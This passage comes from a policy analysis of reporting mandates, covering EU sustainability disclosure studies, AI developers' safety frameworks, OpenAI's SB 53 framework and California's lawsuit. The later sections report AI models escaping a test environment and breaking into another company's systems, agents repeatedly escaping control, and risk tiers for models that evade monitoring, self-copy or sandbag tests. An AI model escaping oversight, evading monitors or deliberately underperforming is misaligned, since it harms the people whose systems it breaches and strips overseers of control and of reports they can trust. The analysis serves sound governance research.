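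Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, tested whether members improved. (Critics call it "bluewashing" when companies use the UN's blue flag to improve their image.) They followed 2,950 publicly traded US companies, only 42 of them members, from 2000 to 2010. They compared changes in members' social and environmental ratings after joining with changes in other companies' ratings over the same years.

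The ratings came from analysts who recorded "strengths" and "concerns" separately. Strengths included recycling programmes and written human rights policies, even if these achieved little. Concerns included hazardous waste, substantial emissions and major controversies over labour standards in the supply chain. A company can usually write a policy cheaply, but it may have to change its core business to reduce emissions or end abuses at distant suppliers. Earlier research that Berliner and Prakash cite supports the distinction, at least for the environment, because it found that concerns were associated with a company's actual pollution and strengths were not.

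After joining, members gained about 1.1 more strengths (out of nine) and about 0.5 more concerns (out of eleven) than non-members. If membership had led companies to deal with their most serious problems, their concerns should have fallen relative to non-members'. Berliner and Prakash conclude that members took cheap, visible steps and avoided costly ones.

Companies choose whether to join, and members already had more strengths and more concerns than other companies before they did, so they may have changed differently even without joining. To address this, Berliner and Prakash also compared each member with five non-members of similar size and profits, and in one version from the same sector. The gaps became smaller, but members still gained more strengths and more concerns.

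Alternatively, analysts may have examined members more closely and so found more to criticise. Analysts recorded no concerns in 83% of cases, and some of those companies may have escaped attention. A further test suggested that analysts paid more attention to members' strengths, but not to concerns about them.

Some doubts remain, because 42 large American companies are a small group and a company may join because it expects trouble, such as a scandal over a supplier. Its concerns would then rise after it joined even if membership had no effect on its conduct. The study is therefore better evidence that joining did not bring costly improvements than that it made companies worse. This is still a poor result for a framework that a third of large European companies named in 2013.

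The same paper describes a smaller comparison that points in a similar direction. Among the 100 largest companies on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange, members of the Compact were no better than others at human rights due diligence. More favourable studies found that members were more likely to have human rights policies or to report under GRI, but a company can do either without changing much else.

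### Schemes that an outsider certifies

Berliner and Prakash attribute the result to the Compact's lack of monitoring and penalties. The history of Responsible Care, a voluntary programme run by the chemical industry, supports this explanation. Early research found that participants did little for the environment beyond what they would have done anyway. In 2005 the programme introduced outside monitoring. Later research found that participants then began to pollute less than other companies, although other changes in the industry could have contributed.

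Researchers have paid more attention to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. A company identifies how it affects the environment, sets objectives, measures its progress and corrects problems. An independent auditor then decides whether to certify this management system, usually site by site. Recital 9 of the directive names a similar scheme, EMAS, but not ISO 14001.

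*Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) uses data on 512 multinational companies outside the service sector from 2013 to 2022. On average, these companies had certified about half their sites. The analysis controls for each company's previous performance, size and several other characteristics. A company with all its sites certified used roughly 16% less energy per unit of sales than one with none, and emitted about 13% less greenhouse gas per unit of energy. Its share of renewable energy was about five percentage points higher.

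The study found no clear difference in emissions per unit of non-renewable energy, so certified companies seem to have switched to renewables without burning fossil fuels more cleanly. Much of the data came from companies' own publications. Managers who were already planning to save energy may also have been more likely to seek certification. The statistical method is designed to correct for this, but it may not do so fully.

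Earlier research is more divided. The same paper lists 16 studies that used measured environmental data instead of managers' opinions. By their main findings, eight favour certification, six found no significant effect and two had mixed results. One of the mixed studies covered 2,690 South Korean plants and found that certification reduced pollution but made plants less energy-efficient, apparently because equipment that removes pollutants uses energy.

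The quality of these studies varies. One of the favourable ones found that 75% of certified US plants had reduced their toxic emissions, but it did not look at uncertified plants, which might have done the same. Four of the six that found no effect compared averages without adjusting for other differences between the companies. *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance*, one of these four, followed 66 Swedish manufacturers with an environmental management system and 50 without one over 12 years. But the largest sample, 7,899 US facilities, also showed no significant link between certification and better performance, so weak methods cannot explain every finding of no effect.

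Only one of the 16 studies covers EMAS. In its sample of 229 highly polluting plants in Italy, both EMAS and ISO 14001 were associated with lower carbon dioxide emissions. The link was stronger in the short run for ISO 14001 and in the long run for EMAS. The lasting result for EMAS is encouraging, but the study covers only one country from 2007 to 2010.

An outside check therefore seems to help, but certification can also be a formality. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* distinguishes companies that build the standard into their daily work from those that do only enough to get the certificate. An auditor checks whether a management system meets the standard's requirements, and a company can meet them with modest objectives.

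### Comparing covered and uncovered companies

The directive did not let companies decide whether it applied to them, which removes one difficulty in the research on the Global Compact. Researchers usually estimate the effect of such a law with difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes in companies the law covers with changes in similar companies it does not cover. Berliner and Prakash used the same method to compare Global Compact members with non-members.

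Suppose a country makes large companies report on the environment, and a neighbouring country has no such law. The figures below are invented.

| | Average emissions before the law | Average emissions after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered companies | 100 tonnes | 85 tonnes | −15 tonnes |
| Uncovered companies | 90 tonnes | 85 tonnes | −5 tonnes |

The uncovered companies also reduced their emissions, perhaps because energy became more expensive. The method assumes that covered companies would have made the same reduction of 5 tonnes without the law, so it attributes the other 10 tonnes to the law. This assumption can hold even if the two groups started at different levels of emissions.

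That assumption can fail if something else affects only one group. For example, investors in the first country might have become more demanding in the same years. If their pressure alone would have led the covered companies to cut 9 tonnes, the law's real effect is 6 tonnes instead of 10. This is a serious concern in estimating the directive's effect, because European investors' interest in social and environmental performance grew very quickly while the directive was in force.

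Self-reported data can distort the estimate in either direction. A covered company may replace a rough figure with a proper measurement that happens to be lower, and its emissions will appear to fall when they haven't. Another may start counting factories it used to leave out, and will appear to pollute more.

Companies may also act before the law applies. Suppose the covered companies emitted 104 tonnes when lawmakers passed the law, then cut this to 100 by the time it took effect because they knew they would soon have to publish the figure. A comparison that starts on the day the law takes effect leaves out that 4-tonne cut, so it understates the law's effect.

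Researchers can check whether the two groups followed similar trends in the years before the law. If they did, the comparison is more credible. But this check cannot detect a new pressure that began at about the same time as the law.

### Activity before the first reports

*Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate* (Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann, 2022) found that companies covered by the directive increased their social and environmental activities, starting before the rules took effect for the 2017 financial year.

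The early start makes sense if companies were preparing to report. A company that will soon have to describe its human rights policy, or explain why it has none, has a reason to write one. It may also want to collect data and fix its worst problems before anyone can read about them. On this reading, the directive changed conduct before any company had published a report under it.

But early action also makes the cause harder to identify. The Sustainable Development Goals and the Paris Agreement were both adopted in 2015. A company that launched a climate programme in 2016 could have been responding to the goals, the agreement, its investors or the coming law.

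Companies can also increase their activity without reducing harm. According to Ernst's more recent paper, *Corporate environmental performance under the NFRD*, earlier research on the directive, including that of Fiechter and colleagues, relied mainly on companies' reporting practices or outside firms' ratings. Such ratings can reward programmes that achieve little, as the American data on strengths and concerns showed. A company that wrote five new policies could receive a better rating while its factories emitted as much as before.

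### Emissions after the directive

Ernst therefore looked at greenhouse gas emissions, waste and water use. The study compares companies in the EU that met the directive's size thresholds with US companies that operated only domestically, using 15,414 yearly observations from 2010 to 2021. It treats 2016, when member states began to write the directive into national law, as the starting point.

Ernst's main estimate is that the directive reduced covered companies' total emissions by about 22% from what they would otherwise have been. The effect grew as more member states applied the law. Waste fell by about 21%, but Ernst considers the fall in water use too uncertain to count. Ernst gives a range of 14–22% for total emissions, but the 14% appears to be the estimate for direct emissions alone. The corresponding estimate for total emissions is about 17%.

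Either figure is surprisingly large for a law that did not require any company to publish its emissions. A reduction of about a fifth is possible, but its size is a reason to examine other explanations closely.

The results also vary by industry. The table gives averages for all companies in the sample, and the last column shows whether the estimated change is larger than chance would readily explain.

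| Industry | Average yearly emissions per company | Estimated change in total emissions | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financials | 0.4 million tonnes | −22% | Yes |
| Health care | 0.8 million tonnes | −25% | Yes |
| Industrials | 1.9 million tonnes | −16% | Weakly |
| Utilities | 8.0 million tonnes | −14% | No |
| Energy | 13.6 million tonnes | −8% | No |
| Materials | 13.9 million tonnes | −11% | No |

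The clearest reductions were in industries that emit relatively little. A 22% cut at an average financial company amounts to about 78,000 tonnes a year, which is less than a 1% cut at an average energy company. Ernst suggests that heavy polluters did not respond because doing so would have required large investments, and that they may need binding targets specific to their industry.

Members of the Global Compact similarly improved where doing so was cheap. But the directive may still have affected heavy polluters. All three estimates for these industries are negative, and dividing the sample by industry leaves fewer companies in each group, which makes a real effect harder to detect. The detailed results also include a significant fall of about half in energy companies' direct emissions, which Ernst overlooks in the discussion.

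In financial and health care companies, most of the reduction was in emissions from suppliers. These emissions could have fallen because the companies chose cleaner suppliers, as the theory behind the directive would predict. They could also have fallen without the companies doing anything, if European suppliers were using cleaner electricity for unrelated reasons.

Companies published some of the data, and the data provider estimated the rest. Ernst adjusted for the difference between published and estimated figures. That adjustment corrects for estimates that are consistently too high or too low, but it may not correct for a company changing what it counts once it has to report.

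### Could something else explain the fall?

After statistical adjustment, European and American companies' emissions followed similar trends in the three years before 2016, which supports Ernst's comparison. This similarity is a little harder to reconcile with the finding that companies acted early. They may have written policies and started programmes in 2015 or 2016, and emissions fell only later.

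Ernst also tested 2,017 companies in Japan and Switzerland, which the directive did not cover. If the directive had caused the fall in Europe, these companies should not have shown a similar change after 2016, but they also showed a significant fall. Ernst points out that they were already following a different trend before 2016, probably because of national policies, and concludes that a general international trend cannot explain the European result.

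That conclusion is too strong. Japan and Switzerland had followed a different path earlier, so the test cannot reliably measure what happened there and therefore cannot rule out an international trend. If national policies could reduce emissions in those countries, other European climate policies could also have contributed to the fall in the EU. The comparison between Europe and the United States includes only one country-specific variable, the price of imported crude oil, so it captures few national differences such as climate policy.

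Ernst examined about 376 US companies with at least one subsidiary in the EU, and estimates that their total emissions fell by about 19% compared with purely domestic companies. Ernst sees this as an example of the "Brussels effect", in which companies outside the EU adopt its rules so that they can do business there.

However, owning a European subsidiary did not by itself bring a US company under the directive, because the subsidiary also had to be a large public-interest company. Many of the 376 companies probably had no duty to report. Their emissions nevertheless fell by almost as much as those of the European companies that had to report. The directive's influence may have spread, as Ernst argues, but pressure from investors and customers on large international companies everywhere could also explain the result.

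Ernst considers the results consistent with studies of stricter disclosure laws elsewhere. But *An Overview of Corporate Sustainability Reporting Legislation in the European Union* (2024) notes that recent research reviews found ambiguous evidence about the consequences of mandatory sustainability reporting, including its effects on conduct. The directive probably led some companies to do more, and may have reduced emissions in some industries. The 22% estimate is better treated as an upper limit than as the likely effect.

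### Why a mandate could work where citations do not

A reporting law can change what a company does even if the company ignores the framework it cites. Suppose Birch, the invented clothing company that cites the UN Guiding Principles without examining its suppliers, has to report on the environment for the first time. Its accountants add up the electricity bills for all its shops, and the total shocks the managers into replacing the old heating systems. Birch's emissions fall, but it still hasn't examined its suppliers.

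Ernst describes several ways a reporting law could change conduct, drawing on New Governance, a theory that favours flexible laws combining state requirements with companies' own initiative. Preparing a report can show managers where their company falls short. Publishing it can embarrass a company that trails its competitors. Investors, trade unions and campaign groups can also use the information to demand improvements.

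Birch's managers changed the heating because of what they learned while preparing the report, so the change did not depend on anyone reading it. Embarrassment and outside pressure require readers, and readers had trouble comparing companies. Commercial databases partly solve this problem for investors by standardising the published figures and estimating missing ones. Ernst suspects that investor pressure was the main cause of the fall in emissions, but had no data to test this.

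None of these mechanisms requires a company to name a framework, so the citation rate, whether low or high, is weak evidence of whether the directive changed conduct. A framework could still help, for example by giving Birch's accountants a method for calculating emissions, but they could use that method without naming the framework in the report.

The fall in emissions also does not show that free choice of framework was a good policy. Ernst presents the results as support for flexible regulation, but nearly all the covered companies could choose their framework, so the study cannot separate the effect of having to report from the effect of that choice. Ernst acknowledges that it does not test whether stricter rules would have worked better. A more direct test would compare changes in emissions in Spain and Italy, where companies had to use outside standards, with changes in countries that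 left the choice open. Another would compare covered companies that named a framework with those that named none.

There is also much less evidence on social matters than on the environment. Ernst does not measure working conditions or human rights. A retailer can read its electricity use from a bill, but it has to send someone to a supplier's factory to find out whether the workers there are free to leave. A reporting law that prompts companies to save energy may do much less for workers at their suppliers.

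## What AI developers have written and done so far

Before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, no American state told AI developers what to put in a safety framework. Twelve developers had published one after promising to at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents and found that most contained few firm commitments. Six other companies that had made the same promise, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published a framework.

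### Twelve frameworks before the mandate

Researchers at SaferAI compared each document with 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process.

Each criterion has a score from 0% to 100%. A developer gets 0% if it does not mention the subject, 25% for limited information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 75% for substantial detail with only minor gaps. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). Under one criterion, the researchers looked for a risk tolerance, the most risk a developer will accept. A developer could express this as a number of deaths for biological weapons or a sum of money for cyberattacks, or describe a scenario in words.

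Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, ahead of Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). The other seven scored between 8% and 18%, and the median was 18%.

The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary developer that matched the best of its peers on every criterion. Suppose there were only two criteria, testing and audits. If one developer scored 75% on testing and 0% on audits, and another scored 25% and 50%, both would average 37.5%, but the peer ceiling would be 62.5%. For the twelve real documents, the peer ceiling was 54%, three times the median score. Most developers could therefore have raised their scores a great deal by copying commitments that competitors had already published.

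| Group of criteria | Median | Best developer | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The gap between the median and the peer ceiling is widest for governance, which includes audits, clear responsibilities and board oversight. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers can borrow these practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI may still be under development. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 also offer more help on governance than on any other subject. Seven of the twelve developers scored 0% on internal audit, and the lack of a ready-made standard for catastrophic risks cannot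 explain this, because ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits.

All twelve developers scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. Most scored near zero for looking for unknown dangers, and their plans for a model that escapes human control mainly described research still to be done. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so if their competitors' safeguards became weaker, they could weaken their own and still be consistent with their documents.

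Some developers had also weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear explanation. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish their reasons for any material change.

The scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A score of 18% does not mean that a developer does 18% of what safety requires.

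### Promises and practice

The researchers judged only what developers had written in their frameworks, so a developer that made impressive promises would score well even if it broke them, and careful testing would not make up for a short document.

xAI is an example of poor follow-through. It had committed to sharing its evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. xAI had also set specific danger thresholds in a draft of its framework. Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded those thresholds, and the final version, published a month after the model, no longer contained them.

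The researchers also gave credit for having a process, whether or not it was a good one. A developer could score well for defining a clear threshold for dangerous capabilities, even if the threshold was so high that a dangerous model would pass.

The scores depend on judgement too. AI Lab Watch, which assesses developers on a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. The criteria come from a proposal led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the paper. However, the researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so others can check them.

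These results do not measure how often developers cite a framework only for appearance, since a developer can cite NIST without promising anything or make firm promises without citing anyone. To judge a citation, a reader has to check what commitments the developer attaches to it.

### The standards that OpenAI cites

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's safety framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. The table lists the outside standards the framework cites and any step OpenAI connects to each.

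| Outside standard | How OpenAI describes its use | Step connected to it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | "Informed by" it | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | "Informed by" it | None |
| Responsible Scaling Policies, proposed by the research organisation METR | "Draws on" the proposal | None |
| "Industry best practices" | "Draws on" them | None, and OpenAI does not specify the practices |
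| ISO 27001, on information security | Security programme "aligned with" it | Certification |
| ISO 27017, 27018 and 27701, on cloud security and privacy | Security programme "aligned with" them | None |
| SOC 2 Type II, a type of audit of a company's controls | Security programme "supported by" it | Audits |
| EU Code of Practice | Document meant to meet its requirements | A plan to correct any departures, and rules on when to update a model report |

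OpenAI cites the two best-known standards for managing AI risk but doesn't name anything it did because of either, and deleting the sentence that mentions them would not change any of its commitments.

OpenAI's document is more specific about information security, where it refers to a certificate and to audits. An outsider can ask to see a certificate, and business customers often do. This fits the prediction that organisations do more where others can check the result, although OpenAI probably had commercial reasons to get certified regardless of what SB 53 required. Outside bodies can also certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, but the document mentions no such certificate.

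OpenAI may still apply much of the NIST framework. OpenAI's practices roughly match NIST's four functions: it assigns responsibility for risk to particular companies and committees, works out how its models could cause harm, tests them and has a plan for incidents. But almost any organisation that manages risk does something similar, so this is weak evidence that NIST influenced OpenAI.

The two differ more clearly on risk tolerance, which NIST advises organisations to determine. OpenAI commits to keeping risks within "acceptable levels" but does not publish those levels, though it may have set them internally. A reader of the document therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI is more like Alder, the invented clothing company that applied the guideline it cited, or Birch, which only cited it.

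OpenAI's document addresses SB 53's first item, on outside standards, in two sentences, which shows how little disclosure the item can produce. OpenAI is only one of the developers the law covers, so its document does not establish how common such citations are.

### Firm dates and flexible limits

OpenAI's firmest commitments are procedural. It will publish any material change to the document, with reasons, within 30 days, which is also SB 53's deadline. It will reassess the document at least every 12 months and decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. California's attorney general could check most of these commitments by looking at dates.

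OpenAI's commitments about dangerous models leave it more discretion. It firmly promises not to release a model until it has reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level, but the company itself decides what is acceptable. It also decides whether a model has reached a danger threshold partly through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and it says only that it "may" consult outside experts.

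This is roughly what a cautious lawyer would recommend under a law that holds developers to their own words. It does not prove that lawyers weakened the document, because uncertainty in the science of testing could also explain it. OpenAI has, however, taken one useful precaution by treating models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

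The most specific part of the document is a system of three risk tiers. OpenAI gives tiers for three of its four categories of risk:

- **Cyberattacks:** a tier 1 model gives about as much help as public sources, or helps with known methods. A tier 2 model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. At tier 3, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
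- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** tier 2 begins when a model can help a novice with basic technical training to create a known biological or chemical threat. At tier 3, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or complete the whole process itself with the right equipment.
- **Loss of control:** a tier 2 model can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. A tier 3 model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can work alone for long periods, and its developer can no longer reliably tell whether it is evading control.

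The fourth category, harmful manipulation, covers uses such as election interference. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and sets no tiers for it. This matters more in the EU than in California, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation.

OpenAI's tiers describe dangerous abilities in far more detail than the NIST framework does. But OpenAI does not list the safeguards required at each tier. It commits only to tailoring its measures to the model's capabilities "as appropriate". An outsider who knew a model's tier would therefore still not know which safeguards OpenAI had to apply.

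### The Midas Project's accusations

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own documents. Its first accusation, in February 2026, concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an older policy on severe risks. The Frontier Governance Framework did not exist yet.

Fortune (2026) reported a dispute over when a model with high cyber risk needed extra safeguards. OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently over long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not been shown to do. It acknowledged that its policy's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

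OpenAI explained what its promise meant when it released the model that critics said had broken it. It may have intended that meaning all along. But a company that cites GRI or an ISO standard cannot clarify the text this way, because someone else wrote it. Outside standards have this advantage largely regardless of their quality.

The second accusation, in September, concerned the document OpenAI had since written for SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had made three major releases since May without publishing a risk tier for any of them in any category: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project also alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish a required assessment of loss of control.

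OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had evaluated GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. But according to the Midas Project, that framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

OpenAI's promise is somewhat less strict than Forlini describes. Forlini says OpenAI committed to assigning each new model a tier in all four categories, with different mitigations for each tier. But OpenAI's document has no tiers for harmful manipulation and doesn't list mitigations by tier. OpenAI also promises to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", so it could argue that it never promised to publish a tier for every model.

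That defence would be weak for cyberattacks. OpenAI writes that it uses the cyber tiers as "measurable thresholds for decision-making", and it gave Astra the Preparedness Framework's highest cyber rating, "critical". Choosing one of three tiers would hardly have been impracticable once it had decided that the model was that dangerous. OpenAI may have chosen a tier without publishing it, but it also states that it records its assessment results in the reports SB 53 requires it to publish.

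The accusation is strongest on loss of control, because OpenAI writes without qualification that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from this risk. If it made no such estimate for Astra, it departed from its own document. If it made one but published nothing about it, it may have breached its separate duty under SB 53 to summarise its risk assessments.

OpenAI could answer that it describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, and that SB 53 does not require a summary to use the labels in the developer's framework. Stelling and colleagues also credited OpenAI's earlier framework with tracking several related dangers separately, including models that copy themselves, undermine safeguards or deliberately underperform in tests. Results on those dangers might amount to an assessment of loss of control under other headings. But readers would have to piece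 that assessment together themselves, and the law is meant to spare them that work.

The Midas Project used only public documents, comparing OpenAI's framework with the reports on three releases, and published its accusation within weeks of the last release. This supports the view that empty promises are easier to detect among a handful of AI developers than among thousands of European companies. But the comparison depended on OpenAI's framework including tiers specific enough to check.

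### One document for the law and another for the work

OpenAI now has two documents on severe risks. It uses the Preparedness Framework to decide how to manage these risks, including where its practices go beyond the law, and the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets its legal duties. Anthropic made a similar division in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the older policy because it was more comprehensive.

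A developer can have legitimate reasons to keep a legal document separate from its working safety policy. SB 53 and the EU's Code each define risks in their own way, and their thresholds depend on the computing power used to train a model, while a safety team may care more about what the model can do. The team may also want to change its methods without rewriting a legal document each time. OpenAI is open about having both, and describes the legal document as an application of the relevant parts of its working policy.

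Companies similarly keep one set of accounts for the tax office and another for their managers, which is legitimate as long as someone can reconcile the two. The same test suits safety documents, and OpenAI did not pass it with Astra. Forlini describes the "critical" cyber rating as applying to a model that can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own, which closely resembles tier 3. OpenAI could have explained in one sentence how the two ratings correspond, but it did not.

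Other details suggest that OpenAI wrote the text mainly for regulators. The company describes it as designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". Its definition of loss of control includes acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, a list that comes from SB 53. OpenAI's legal staff oversee updates, although safety staff can propose them. When OpenAI released its new models, it published their ratings under the other document.

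OpenAI and Anthropic may have stronger working policies than the frameworks they publish under SB 53. Meyer and Rowan's theory usually describes the reverse, an organisation whose public structure looks better than the work behind it. Stronger working policies are better for safety, but they may be easier to abandon. SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law, so if its more ambitious promises are in a separate policy, it may be able to drop them without breaking that rule.

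How far this is true depends on which documents a court would count as part of the legal framework. OpenAI writes that its legal framework and its Preparedness Framework "together describe" its practices, and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for how it decides on releases. The attorney general could argue that those parts of the Preparedness Framework belong to the legal framework. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may also cover promises in the Preparedness Framework. A developer could remove the doubt by committing, in its legal framework, to follow both documents.

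### Similar topics, uneven commitments

Developers' frameworks resemble each other in structure and language. OpenAI credits METR with first proposing Responsible Scaling Policies, and Anthropic still uses that name. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve developers monitored two to four kinds of risk, typically chosen from cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Most did not explain why they chose some risks and left out others.

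Many also used the same cautious phrases, such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", in passages on important actions like pausing development. OpenAI's 2026 document contains several examples, so the new law has not ended this practice.

The developers had not converged on the strongest commitments. Only Meta and xAI described concrete scenarios of how a model could cause a catastrophe. Meta's included an end-to-end attack that compromised a company's entire well-protected computer network. Another developer could have adapted Meta's scenarios with little effort. Only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to a chief risk officer, and the median score for that criterion was 0%.

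European companies converged more on greenhouse gas reporting, where many followed a single method, the GHG Protocol. AI developers hold similar views on which topics a framework should cover, but they have no method as settled as the GHG Protocol for measuring whether a model is too dangerous to release.

A citation of "industry best practices" can therefore refer to what most developers write, which scores about 18% on the SaferAI criteria, or to the best that any developer has written on each point, which together scores 54%. SB 53 and OpenAI both accept the phrase without specifying which meaning applies. A regulator could make the phrase more specific by publishing the best existing commitment on each of the law's ten matters and asking developers to explain why they had not adopted it.

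### What the reporting duty missed

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and broke into another company's systems. SB 53 did not cover the incident, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote the law as a state senator, called this a mistake.

As Fortune (2026) explains, developers generally have to report an incident only if it causes injury or damage, so a break-in that hurts nobody can go unreported even if it shows that a developer's safeguards do not work. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because the same fault may cause a crash the next time. SB 53 does not cover most of the equivalent events in AI.

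A deadline that begins when a developer discovers an incident also gives developers more time to report if they monitor their models badly. OpenAI says it learned of the break-in only when the victim told it, days later, so the law's 15 days would not have started until then.

The state later learned of many more cases while investigating OpenAI. The company told the California Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. It is hard to judge severity from the number alone, since it could include both brief lapses and serious attacks, but regulators trying to learn which safeguards fail would want to know about every case.

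Ziosi and colleagues support SB 53's approach, but they also conclude that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Gaps in incident reporting are a particularly serious problem for the case for a light first law, which depends on the state learning from developers' reports. If developers need not report the most instructive failures, the state accepts the drawbacks of waiting but learns less from it.

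Fortune reports that OpenAI called in August for rules that go beyond reporting. The company may have been sincere, since it had just seen how its own safeguards could fail, but stricter rules can also protect a large company from smaller competitors that cannot afford to comply. Whatever its motive, OpenAI could have added precise limits on testing to its own framework without waiting for a new law, and SB 53 would have made them binding.

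### The state's lawsuit

California's first major action against OpenAI grew out of the break-in. At the end of September, the California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), which described a formal investigation of the incident and broader monitoring of whether AI companies were complying with state law. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

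The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a long-established claim against conduct that endangers the community. The complaint's heading does not list SB 53 or any other legal ground, although the Unfair Competition Law allows the state to sue over business practices that break other laws.

The state's central allegation is that OpenAI's conduct did not match its words. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments with constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If the state proves this, it will have much better evidence of a gap between policy and practice than anyone could get from published documents.

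These are only allegations so far. According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company says it takes the problem seriously and has cooperated with the attorney general. The state disputes that OpenAI cooperated, alleging that it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

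SB 53 requires a developer to follow only its published safety framework, not its internal policies. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies mainly to released models. It covers models in internal use only "in some cases", where they might get around human oversight. The models that broke out in July were experimental versions under test. OpenAI might therefore have followed the framework for every released model and still had the same accident.

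## Whether a common standard, audits or penalties would make the difference

Some researchers think the directive's results were weak less because firms could choose their framework than because hardly anyone checked the reports. *Are firms (getting) ready for the corporate sustainability reporting directive?* (Kosi and Relard, 2024) cites Aureli and colleagues (2018), who found that reports were less credible without assurance, an independent auditor's check of what a report says. It also cites Vander Bauwhede and Van Cauwenberge (2022), who concluded that mandatory reporting should come with assurance. *Research finds barriers to supervision & lack of transparency* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2022) summarises a related complaint from Frank Bold that in most countries it was unclear which authority had to supervise the reports.

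These critics do not necessarily defend free choice. Aureli and colleagues also questioned how much discretion companies had over reporting itself, and Frank Bold wanted detailed standards as well as better supervision. But the two explanations lead to different predictions. If free choice is the problem, a common standard should improve reports even when nobody audits them, whereas if the problem is a lack of checking, audits should improve them even when companies choose their own framework.

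| | Companies choose their framework | Companies must use set standards |
|---|---|---|
| **No compulsory check of the content** | Most member states under the directive | No member state |
| **Compulsory assurance** | France, for larger companies | Italy and Spain under the directive, with some choice left; the whole EU under its successor |

The empty combination is unfortunate, because it would show what a standard achieves by itself.

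### A new standard and an audit in the same year

The CSRD, the directive's successor, replaced free choice with the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), which the EU-funded advisory body EFRAG drafted. It also made "limited" assurance compulsory, in which an auditor does fewer checks than for financial statements and states only that nothing came to light to suggest a serious error. Financial statements require "reasonable" assurance, which means enough work for the auditor to state that the report is right in all important respects. Large listed companies, banks and insurers with over 500 employees, most of which the old directive had covered, published their first reports under the new rules in 2025.

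The ESRS have ten topical standards, covering subjects such as climate change, pollution, a company's own workforce and workers in its supply chain. Each company assesses which topics are material and makes the disclosures specified for them. Companies therefore can no longer choose their framework, but they still have some control over how much of the ESRS they apply.

Frank Bold's *Research sheds light onto companies’ first year sustainability disclosures*, published in October 2025, reports that 15% of companies in its sample described their impacts in 2024, compared with 94% of a similar sample in 2025.

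Both studies sampled 100 companies, but the samples differed. Torán, Němeček and colleagues (2024) carried out the earlier study, *Preparation for implementation of the EU Sustainability Reporting Standards*, for Frank Bold. Frank Bold's *Are Businesses Embracing the ESRS* lists that study's five sectors as textiles, finance, road transport, energy, and food and drink. *Progress in Companies’ Sustainability Reports* (Rajabally, 2025) adds pharmaceuticals and mining for the later study, for which analysts had read 50 reports by August 2025.

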